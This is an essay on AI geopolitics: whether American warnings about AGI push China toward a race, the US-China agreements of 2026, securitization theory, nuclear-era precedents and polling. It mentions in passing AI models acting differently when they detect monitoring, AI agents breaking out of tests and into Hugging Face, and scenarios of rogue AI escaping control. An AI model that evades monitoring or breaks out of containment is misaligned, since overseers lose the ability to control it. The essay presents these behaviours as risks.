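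Xi Jinping's own statements are consistent with this. In July 2026, he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should ensure AI always stays under human control and promptly improve their measures against losing control of it. China News Service reported that he also opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI. Xinhua, the state news agency, quoted him as saying that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation and not one country's solo. A leader who privately thought AGI was decisive might say the same things in public, especially if his country was behind, but Xi was not trying to rouse his officials to win a race to AGI.

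Chinese state and Party media discuss AGI and superintelligence openly, and they publish a range of views:

- In January, the *People's Daily* ran a conversation with Zeng Yi, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing, on why the world was paying attention to superintelligence.
- In June, Yang Jianlei argued in the Party magazine *Hongqi Wengao* that AI is a tool of production and not a mind, and that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic mistakes.
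- In November, Fan Yaolin, a researcher at a centre under the industry ministry, wrote in *Guangming Daily* that society should want AGI only if people can observe it, trace what it does and constrain it.

Fan also criticized building AGI first and adding guardrails later, because models may behave differently when they detect monitoring. American safety researchers make the same argument. Yang and Fan disagree about how strange AI might become, but neither relies on the claim that the first builder would dominate everyone else.

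### What Chinese companies want

Some Chinese companies are much more ambitious than the government. Brookings names two leaders who do talk about AGI, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Eddie Wu of Alibaba. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), adds that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies have started to take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

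These ambitions are weak evidence for the critics' prediction, because Chinese developers did not need an essay addressed to Washington to learn what American laboratories were trying to build. They read American research, and American companies accuse several of them of training models on the outputs of American models.

The difference between the companies and the state could also shrink quickly. Beijing has not stopped its companies from pursuing AGI, so China could come close to building it without any official deciding that it should. If Chinese leaders came to see AGI as decisive, they would already have capable teams to fund.

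### Chip controls as a signal

Beijing may have learned more about what Washington valued from American export controls than from any essay. The controls reduced American companies' sales and annoyed allies, so they showed more convincingly than a forecast, which anyone can publish, that the US government thought advanced AI chips were important.

Beijing seems to have concluded mainly that it needed its own chips. Yang called dependence on foreign high-end training chips one of China's main bottlenecks. He argued that outside pressure often stimulates innovation, and hoped it would push China to abandon the Western habit of simply adding more computing power and electricity. China was subsidizing its chip industry long before 2022, so the controls reinforced an existing policy.

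Beijing's response to looser export controls is better evidence of how it views AGI than anything its officials have said. After the United States relaxed its restrictions on Nvidia's H200, Beijing limited imports of the chip to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to Brookings. A government that thought AGI was decisive and close would probably have bought as many as it could. If it expected a longer contest, it might have refused them to avoid relying on a supplier that Washington could cut off. Whether or not Beijing thinks AGI is decisive, it wasn't acting as though the next year or two would settle the contest.

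### How American warnings sound in Beijing

American warnings reach China quickly. On 8 September 2026, Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers feared uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Two days later, a Chinese state news site was carrying a *Global Times* report about the warning (translated in Cowhig 2026, *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*). So if Beijing isn't racing to AGI, the reason isn't that nobody there has heard the arguments.

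But Chinese officials often distrust the people making these warnings. After Amodei called for slower progress that month, Beijing dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). The suspicion is understandable, since Amodei also wanted to keep the export controls and warned about the dangers of a Chinese lead.

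Distrust could reduce the attention hazard. A Chinese official who thinks American talk of superintelligence is a tactic has reason to doubt both that it would give a country a decisive advantage and that it might kill everyone. The same official will also be hard to persuade that both countries should slow down.

In an essay published on 13 September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named six principal risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the country's political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) describes Beijing's more immediate fear as people using AI to tear society apart. That fear gives a government reason to control AI tightly even if it never worries about superintelligence.

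Beijing may also be too confident that it could shut down a rogue AI. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that its response could be to pull the plug, black out the internet and arrest those responsible. This confidence does little harm while officials see AI as an industry to be managed. But if they became convinced that superintelligence was strategically decisive and still thought they could switch it off, they would have the combination of beliefs that most favours racing to build it.

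Some policymakers in Beijing are more worried. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes them preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers had raised. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, ran a commentary that treated loss of control as a real risk. It explained Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the whole planet into paperclips, and cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that people lose control of AI completely. It criticized American policy for putting too little emphasis on safety, and insisted that stopping AI development was not the answer.

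Here, warnings about AGI's dangers from people who worry about it had clearly reached an official Chinese outlet, whereas the listener in Karnofsky's story notices only how powerful AGI would be.

### The agreements of September and November

The two governments began a dialogue on AI after a summit in May. Xi visited Washington for three days in September, and on the 26th both governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. Analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the September agreement established a formal dialogue mechanism, with the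 next session due in November.

An incident channel is a modest but sensible agreement. If an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, Beijing might mistake this for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. The channel can be useful even if neither side trusts the other's intentions or slows its own development.

On a smaller matter, the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance to the U.S. position and respects the U.S. formulation", according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The ministry's statement doesn't commit China to using the term.

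On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and gave regulators 60 days to write a legal definition. The new name covers all AI, including ordinary systems already in use, so American documents that mention "super intelligence" after September are poor evidence that their writers expect superintelligence in the usual sense. The "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced five days later may simply be a task force on AI.

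After the American president renamed AI "super intelligence", the scholar Jiang Yuhao responded in a Chinese policy journal that heavy spending on AI had failed to raise productivity much outside the technology industry. This is only one scholar's opinion, but it is nearly the opposite of alarm, and it suggests that grand American language does not easily provoke China.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day, Trump said they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. According to jacquesthibs, China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

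Nobody outside the talks can therefore say what the guardrails are, whether they cover companies or only governments, or how either side would check that the other follows them. The commitment on military decisions has a precedent in 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's wording seems broader, but "involved" could mean anything from a person approving each strike to a person switching on a system that then chooses its own targets. As the Americans described them, neither promise limits how capable a model either country may build.

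### The warning in *Qiushi*

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi* published a long article on global AI governance under the byline Qing Yuan. It said that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with what people expect and might even threaten human survival. The term usually means a runaway process in which AI keeps improving itself, although some Chinese readers took it more loosely to mean an "intelligence burst".

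Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. jacquesthibs notes that other readers might take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

The rest of the article gives some support to the second reading. The warning comes at the end of a paragraph that also covers faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan then complains that certain countries have imposed repeated export controls, and argues that the resulting mistrust is holding up cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. The article calls for firm red lines and for keeping AI under human control, but not for slower development. It recommends that countries start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster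 relief, which is probably not where someone would begin if they thought human survival was soon at stake.

On 27 November, *Qiushi*'s website repeated the warning word for word. This suggests that the editors didn't regret it, but they reprinted the article's whole section on challenges, so they may not have singled out the warning. The timing is also ambiguous, because an official journal may publish on AI governance just before a summit either to prepare readers for an agreement or to strengthen China's image as the responsible party.

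The article also stayed closer to existing policy than it might seem. Xi had already called for keeping AI under human control, and the website's July commentary had discussed AI that pursues its own goals. The new step was to describe the threat to human survival in the printed journal, in the journal's own words rather than a foreign scientist's. The article shows that an official can now raise the danger without contradicting the Party, which matters for any negotiation, but it is not evidence that Beijing has decided to act on the danger.

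### Rivalry and cooperation on the same days

The two governments became both more cooperative and more competitive. On 26 September, the day they announced the incident channel, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also said he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI because America was leading by a lot, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). The American rule limiting Chinese companies' access to chips in foreign data centres took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

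More capable AI could explain both the agreements and the new chip rule. It makes a lead more valuable and accidents more frightening, so a government might tighten chip controls and open a hotline for the same reason. The warnings came before both, but that isn't enough to credit the people who publicized the danger for the agreements or to blame them for the rule.

The record counts more clearly against the critics' prediction. More than two years after *Situational Awareness*, China's public policy still favours applications and domestically made chips, and its leaders have not adopted the idea that AGI is a decisive prize. The prediction could still come true. AI became much more impressive during 2026, and Chinese leaders may be slow to change a policy that has worked well. Their private views could also differ from what they publish. A secret programme is possible, though China's shortage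 of advanced chips would limit it and large data centres are hard to hide.

If Beijing lifted its limits on the H200 and began buying every advanced chip that Washington allowed, even though this hurt its own chipmakers, that would be an early sign that it had come to see AGI as urgent. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether American arguments or American products had persuaded it.

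## AGI presented as a shared threat or as a strategic prize

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress for a crash programme to acquire AGI. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar asked Congress to outlaw superintelligence. Both proposals treated superhuman AI as too important for ordinary politics, but the first aimed to beat a rival and the second to stop the technology.

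Securitization theory, from political science, might explain why warnings about AGI sometimes lead people towards a race and sometimes towards a ban. Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies extraordinary measures.

### From a speech to an emergency

On this theory, security is a status that people give to an issue, according to *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares AI policy in the United States, the European Union and China. The process has several steps:

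1. A speaker with some authority describes a threat.
2. The speaker says what the threat endangers, usually a country, and claims that its survival is at stake.
3. The speaker proposes an extraordinary measure as the way out.
4. The audience whose support the speaker needs accepts the argument.
5. The government can then do things that people would normally reject, such as detaining suspects without trial.

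Gideon Futerman, whose criticism of *Situational Awareness* relies on this theory, gives the example of a power station near a border whose air pollution kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. Nobody would expect that country to bomb the power station. But if a missile killed only five people there, bombing the launch site would seem a possible response.

The same steps fit very different proposals about AI:

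| | *Situational Awareness* | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | A former OpenAI researcher | A senator and a representative |
| Threat | China getting superintelligence first | Superintelligence itself |
| What needs protection | The United States and its allies | Everyone |
| Audience | American officials | Congress |
| Extraordinary measure | A government AGI project | A ban, and a pause in advanced AI |

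Neither proposal has got past the fourth step, since the government has adopted neither measure.

A speaker who calls AGI a prize makes it a security issue by adding that a rival who won it could threaten the country's survival. Without that claim, the prize could be purely commercial, like one that investors would pursue.

Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver's *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009) developed the idea of macrosecuritization, in which the thing that needs protection is larger than a state. Earlier work had concentrated on states and similar groups, partly because they can easily present one another as threats and partly because it is hard to find an audience for protecting anything larger. Macrosecuritization can still divide the world, as it did in the Cold War, when each side claimed to be defending a whole way of life. People who present AGI as a shared threat are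 attempting a macrosecuritization that covers all of humanity.

### Why the nation usually comes first

The political scientist Nathan Sears wrote his dissertation on why states so rarely take extraordinary action against threats to humanity, and the tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reprints its abstract. He found that success in getting such action depended mainly on whether the great powers agreed or were rivals. Some people described a danger to humanity, while others described a danger to the nation. When the national framing prevailed, governments feared a foreign enemy more than the shared danger and put their own power first.

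The dissertation examines three cases in detail: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942 to 1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968 to 1972), and AI since 2014. Futerman lists ten issues that Sears considered, including global warming, biodiversity loss and the hole in the ozone layer. By Futerman's account, efforts to protect humanity at least partly succeeded against the ozone hole, biological weapons, nuclear proliferation and nuclear winter, while in the significant failures, concern for national survival took priority.

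In *Existential security*, Hobson (2023) observes that Sears was largely positive about presenting existential risks as security threats to make them more urgent. Sears may be too optimistic, because emergency measures give somebody unusual powers even when the aim is to save humanity. Many useful safety measures, such as technical standards and tests of AI models, also don't require an emergency. Futerman worries that officials would treat these measures as distractions once they believed national survival depended on AI supremacy.

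### The word counts

Futerman argued that Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* presents AGI almost exclusively in national terms. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and 6 of "humanity". Of its 7 uses of "existential", only one clearly refers to the risk that AGI poses to humanity, and three refer to an "existential race" with China. Aschenbrenner worried most that China or another adversary would steal the weights of an automated AI researcher just before AI began improving itself rapidly.

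The counts are a fair but crude indication of the essay's emphasis. Thirty-one uses in 165 pages is about one every five pages. "National security" is also the ordinary name for a part of the government, so anyone advising that part will use it often. And Aschenbrenner discussed losing control of AI at length without using the word "existential".

A better argument is Futerman's reply to Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to build a large lead and then use some of it for safety. Futerman argued that officials would build the lead only if they believed that national survival depended on it, and would then have to set that belief aside to slow down. The Manhattan Project continued after its leaders knew that Germany had no bomb, which suggests how hard this might be.

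Futerman also thought that not treating AGI as a national emergency might delay its development, because AGI could be so expensive that only a government project could pay for it. That argument looks much weaker now that private companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

Some readers defended Aschenbrenner's essay by arguing that critics should show its factual claims were false instead of complaining about their effects. If China really was about to enter a race, saying so would not cause it. But the essay also recommended a particular response, which people could reject while accepting its forecasts.

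### The atomic scientists' campaign

Some of the people building the atomic bomb were among the first to describe it as a shared threat. In June 1945, before the first test, a committee of Manhattan Project scientists chaired by James Franck warned the government that it couldn't keep its discoveries secret indefinitely and that a nuclear arms race would follow. They advised against using the bomb to make Japan surrender.

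After Hiroshima, the scientists could campaign openly. Those at Los Alamos founded an association on 30 August 1945, and a national federation followed. They helped publicize the danger through a book and a nine-minute film, both titled *One World or None*. Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard founded another committee in May 1946 to raise money and warn the public.

At home, the scientists successfully opposed a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in atomic energy. In August 1946, President Truman signed a law that put a civilian commission in charge.

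International control of atomic weapons also seemed possible for a time. In January 1946, the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly created a commission to propose how to eliminate them. In March, an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and the plants that could make bomb material.

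Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the UN commission on 14 June. Under Baruch's plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union feared that this would preserve the American monopoly, and wanted the existing bombs destroyed first. In July, during the negotiations, the United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll. Ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the plan in December, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

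The scientists' choice of words probably had little to do with this outcome, although it looks like a good example of Sears's pattern, since a story about humanity lost to two stories about national survival. Stalin had known about the Manhattan Project from spies and had ordered a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima, before the Los Alamos scientists founded their association. Their warnings didn't alert him to the bomb, so the campaign wasn't much of an attention hazard. International control needed Stalin's consent, which the campaign had no realistic way of winning. American voters and members of Congress could settle only who controlled atomic energy in the United States.

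Matthew Rendall builds on Sears's work to give a fuller explanation in *Macrosecuritisation Failure and Technological Lock-in*, a 2026 article in the *European Journal of International Relations*. Rendall argues that two features of nuclear weapons explain why states built them and still have them.

When the atomic bomb was new, people disagreed about how dangerous it was. Many scientists and politicians wanted international control or even world government, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognized the danger, governments had built their defences around the bomb and would have found it hard to give up.

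Second, many people think nuclear weapons make major wars rarer, although such a war would be far worse. People alive now get the benefit, while later generations bear much of the risk. If the risk of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, a leader who expected to spend five years in office would face about a 5 percent chance of it in that time, but the chance over a century would be about 63 percent. Each leader can find the risk acceptable, even though a long series of leaders accepting it will probably end in disaster.

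Public fear didn't solve this problem. Surveys found that many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them, but most didn't name it among their country's biggest problems. In securitization terms, they accepted the threat, but they saw it as distant and thought they could do nothing about it.

Rendall thinks AI might become entrenched in the same way, if each more capable system brings immediate benefits and only a small additional risk. Rendall and colleagues add that apparent success in controlling AGI could make governments complacent, as the absence of nuclear war has done.

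AGI might go differently from nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union didn't, so any agreement had to deal with that imbalance. Futerman argues that it may be easier to give up superintelligence before anybody has it.

### Framing, rivalry and usefulness

The pattern Sears describes doesn't show that framing causes policy. Politicians who already fear a rival tend to describe new technologies in terms of that rival, so rivalry could produce both the national framing and the failure to cooperate. Sears allowed for this in his theory, in which the stability of the balance of power, the interests of influential domestic groups and leaders' beliefs about threats all affect which framing prevails. There is also a risk of circularity, because a historian who knows that a country built a weapon may be inclined to conclude that the national framing had prevailed.

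But rivalry can't be the whole explanation either. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals when they both joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and the agreement to protect the ozone layer in the 1980s. In both cases, restraint seemed to require little sacrifice. The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer were useful in refrigerators and spray cans but gave nobody a military advantage. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, partly because the United States already had nuclear weapons and gained little from biological ones.

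Usefulness may therefore explain the successes better than framing or rivalry does. Framing is still relevant to AGI, because nobody knows how useful AGI will be to the state that builds it first. Nixon could judge biological weapons by decades of research, while officials judging AGI have to rely more on forecasts and on the people who write them. Calling AGI decisive makes it seem that a state would give up more by holding back.

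Some evidence suggests that framing does not largely determine AI policy. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* describes governments that have come to talk about AI in similar ways but still govern it differently, and attributes the difference to their institutions. American talk of AGI as a decisive prize has also not yet led China to adopt a policy of racing to AGI.

The timing in the United States also suggests that companies adapted their message to an existing rivalry. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes how leading laboratories had shifted over the previous two years from promising benefits for all of humanity to warning about a contest between nations. The US government had begun to treat China as its main competitor years earlier. Werner thinks invoking China was essentially the only way for the laboratories to get government resources with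 bipartisan support, and adds that the same framing had helped win money for climate policy.

Werner still thought the new message was dangerous, because China could hear it too and might try to stop AI development altogether, perhaps by disrupting the production of advanced chips in Taiwan.

Others think the race framing is already doing damage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that it has helped to reduce international initiatives to toothless statements of principle, and Transformer argues that it is distorting debates about AI in both China and the United States. Both claims are plausible, but it is hard to tell how much stronger those initiatives would have been without the race framing, since the US and Chinese governments would have distrusted each other anyway.

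Rivalry with China seems to have come before the framing, but the framing probably affected which technologies the rivalry was about and what officials thought they should do. This effect is smaller than Futerman's criticism suggests, but it could still matter if the framing persuaded officials to start a crash programme for AGI.

### Testing the messages on the public

An experiment can separate the effect of a message from the rivalry around it. The closest test of these framings is an old one by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report on American attitudes to AI. Every participant read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Zhang and Dafoe then randomly assigned some of them to read one of three short news articles:

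- In the nationalist article, a National Security Council official said that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- In the arms-race article, Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- In the common-humanity article, which also warned of war, Stephen Hawking talked about using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant losing some US advantages. On average, they weakly agreed with both.

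The arms-race article reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The other two articles had little effect on either answer, and none of the three did much to increase support for cooperation. It is unclear why Musk's warning reduced support for military investment more than Hawking's did, since both mentioned war. The difference in speakers may have mattered, or Hawking's appeal to humanity may have distracted from the danger. The nationalist article may have had little effect because everyone had already read that a race was beginning.

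In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, support for arming against China was almost unrelated to support for cooperating with it (a correlation of −0.05). Many people apparently saw no conflict between the two. A warning about shared danger therefore may not reduce support for a race on its own, and Zhang and Dafoe concluded that speakers have to explain the trade-off.

The experiment was about weapons and surveillance, so it provides little evidence about how people respond to the claim that AGI could escape human control. More recent studies are closer to that subject, but none directly compares the two framings.

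*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a discussion at Harvard of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and 20 percent lowered them.

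These newcomers evidently took in the danger as well as the power of AI, unlike the friend in Karnofsky's story. But they had chosen to attend an event about a book with that title, there was no comparison group, and the survey didn't ask whether America should build AGI first.

An experiment by Hoes and Gilardi addressed a different worry, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), stories about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. At least for individuals, then, attention to one danger doesn't have to reduce attention to another.

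A much weaker study recruited 42 people from a LessWrong Telegram channel. About half first imagined being an American president who learns that a Chinese AI is rapidly improving itself and will soon control China's armed forces. They then gave somewhat higher estimates than the others of the chance that the two countries would cooperate. Their average estimate for a robust joint pause, for example, was 19 percent, compared with 13 percent. But about eight of them (38 percent) also authorized a military strike on China. The sample is too small and unusual to support any general conclusion, and people can expect cooperation without wanting it.

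Non-experimental surveys suggest that fear of AI can support both caution and military competition. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the riskier people considered AI, the more they preferred safety over innovation. But *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, found that people who considered AI riskier were also more supportive of military AI, contrary to its hypothesis. This may be because people who call AI risky partly mean that it is important, or because they worry about what their enemies will do with it.

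The first explanation would be good evidence for Karnofsky's idea that "dangerous" tends to imply "powerful". But the survey measured existing attitudes, so it can't show that a warning about AI makes anybody want military AI.

### How much Americans want to lead

Americans care about leading in AI, though how much they seem to care depends on the survey question. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 37 percent of 2,000 adults rated the importance of American leadership 10 out of 10, and 72 percent rated it at least 6. The figures for concern about Chinese leadership were almost identical.

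Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found less enthusiasm. In June 2026, 43 percent of 3,488 adults said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead, 34 percent said somewhat important, and 22 percent said not too or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54 percent versus 34 percent), as were people aged 65 and over compared with those under 30 (56 percent versus 26 percent).

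In the RAND survey, people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership in it, even after RAND accounted for sex, education and age. But they weren't noticeably more or less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND concluded that many people want the US to lead because they see opportunities in AI, and that fear of China comes from broader views about China. This fits the idea that learning about AI makes it seem more worth having, although people who like AI may also be more inclined to learn about it.

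Pew found that 36 percent of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI than the United States, and only 12 percent thought the United States was ahead, although American companies have the strongest models. The mistaken belief that China leads could make claims of an urgent race easier to believe.

People answer differently when a question asks them to weigh leadership against safety. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) describes an April 2026 survey in which most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar result. A coalition of artists' organizations that wants AI regulation paid for that poll, but the two results agree, and both suggest that many people value leadership but are unwilling to give up safety for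 it.

None of this shows how officials would respond. Jones described a disconnect between how people in power have approached the AI race and how voters feel about it. Defence officials see secret intelligence, have a duty to think about rivals, and may take the blame if an enemy gets ahead. Voters can influence officials through elections, but AI is one issue among many. The atomic scientists' experience suggests that a campaign can win over much of the public and still fail to change the most important decision.

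Public concern also doesn't necessarily produce support for a treaty. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international to national regulation of AI. But the agreement of China and the United States would matter most, and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation while Americans had no clear preference.

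### When a country's own AGI is the threat

Discussions of framing often combine two questions: who needs protection, and what threatens them. Separating them gives four possible messages.

| | A rival is the threat | AGI itself is the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the nation | Build AGI before the rival does | Don't build AGI you can't control, and try to stop others from doing so |
| Protect humanity | Build AGI first for everyone's sake | Agree that nobody will build AGI until it is safe |

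Futerman criticized *Situational Awareness* mainly for putting the nation before humanity, but concern for humanity can also lead to a race. Aschenbrenner thought an American victory would be good for the whole world, and Amodei and Bessent have both warned that a Chinese lead would endanger everyone. For the attention hazard, whether an official fears the rival or AGI itself matters more than whether they put the nation or humanity first.

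The message in the top right therefore combines parts of both framings. It is that AGI could be decisive, and that an official's country should fear its own project for this reason. The official can accept this without caring about humanity in general or trusting China.

Katzke and Futerman rely on this message in *The Manhattan Trap* but take no position on how likely a state is to lose control of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues give the same warning in terms of international relations. States currently have no government above them. Superintelligence might let one state rule the others, but if it escaped control, it could end up ruling them all.

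Katzke and Futerman also distinguish a race to superintelligence from the more common aim of keeping a general technological advantage over China. This makes their message easier to accept for officials who want to compete with China, because a country can keep improving its chips, weapons and industry without trying to build superintelligence.

Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons is a partial precedent. The biologist Matthew Meselson argued that American research on them could help poorer countries acquire a cheap weapon of mass destruction, so the United States would be safer if it gave them up. His argument appealed to national security and didn't depend on the Soviet Union doing the same. The Soviet Union later signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its programme, but the United States did not resume making biological weapons. AGI is a much harder case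 because it promises far more than biological weapons did, and a country that gave it up could not rely on a better weapon it already had, as the United States could with nuclear weapons.

The combined message can also fail. An official who accepts that AGI is decisive but doubts that it could escape human control will still see it as a strategic prize. One who accepts both claims may still choose to take the risk. Hendrycks and colleagues, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. An official who fears that a careless rival will lose control of AGI also has a reason to sabotage the rival's project, or to hurry so that a more careful country builds AGI first.

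On the other hand, AI agents broke out of tests in the summer of 2026, so the claim that a country's own AI could turn against it no longer rests only on theory. Trump's conditional acceptance of guardrails that November suggests that he had begun to take some of the danger from American AI seriously but still feared China. He might therefore support safety tests that take a few weeks but reject a pause that would end the US lead.

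## What attention gains for AI governance, and when it outweighs the hazard

Governments rarely restrict a profitable industry unless officials believe a lot is at stake. A law on AI takes up a legislature's time and makes enemies of rich companies. A treaty would require countries to limit their own developers and let foreigners inspect their data centres. An official who used emergency powers to switch off a popular AI model might never be able to prove that this had prevented any harm. People who want such measures therefore need to draw attention to AI's dangers, but the publicity may also convince somebody that AGI is worth racing for.

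Enforcement needs attention too. In his 2026 speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect child workers achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. In 1833 Britain created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

Some measures need less alarm than others. Officials with no opinion about AGI can order tests of a model's hacking ability because they have seen models hack. To support a treaty against building AGI, they have to believe that AGI is possible and extremely dangerous, so campaigning for one carries more of the hazard.

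### The Bletchley summit

In March 2023, about a thousand technology leaders, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter warning about AI's risks. At the end of May, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that compared "the risk of extinction from AI" to pandemics and nuclear war. Days later, British prime minister Rishi Sunak visited the White House and promoted his plan for a global summit on AI, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023).

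The summit took place that November at Bletchley Park. Beforehand, Sunak pressed other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm" (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*). The United States and China both signed a declaration that used similar words. Sunak also announced that AI companies would give governments early access to their systems, though the details were light, according to *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* (Perrigo, 2023). Britain and the United States each created an AI safety institute to test advanced models.

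The timing suggests that the warnings helped cause the summit. Dragos Tudorache, who was steering the European Union's AI law through its parliament, said that Sunak began warning about AI in earnest only after the March letter, and that until then everyone in British politics had been "asleep at the wheel". Tudorache wasn't a neutral witness, because he was criticizing Sunak for warning about AI without regulating it.

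Sunak had other reasons to hold a summit. He was unpopular, had to face an election by January 2025, and wanted Britain to have more influence after Brexit. Critics thought he was courting technology companies. Britain's technology envoy, Joe White, said Sunak had chosen existential risk as the topic to avoid duplicating the work of other forums, such as the G7.

These motives explain why a prime minister would want a summit on AI, and after ChatGPT somebody would probably have held one without them. They don't fully explain why the summit focused on losing control of AI. White's account comes closest, but Sunak could choose that subject only because famous scientists had made it respectable. The warnings therefore probably affected the summit's subject more than whether it happened.

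Britain's response is also weak evidence against the attention hazard. Sunak said in a public speech that humanity could "lose control of AI completely", though he called this unlikely. His government responded by testing other developers' models rather than starting a crash programme to build AGI. He did want a larger AI industry, and in the same speech he promoted £1 billion of spending on supercomputers and promised not to rush to regulate. But Britain could hardly have afforded to race the United States, so its restraint is little evidence of how Washington or Beijing would respond to the same warning.

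### What became of the safety institutes

Britain's institute was well funded from the start. *The AI Safety Institute Network*, by the Centre for Future Generations, lists £100 million for it and $10 million for its American counterpart, though the American figure covers only 2024–25. Narayan said in October 2026 that the British institute had over a hundred technical experts. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, and several of them use its free testing software, Inspect.

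Political interest in safety faded in 2025. Britain and the United States refused to sign the statement from that year's AI summit in Paris. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes Britain's refusal as part of a turn away from AI safety. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Trump administration turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a mission that included "US dominance" of AI standards, according to Robertson's *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute*. The international network of institutes later dropped "safety" from its name too.

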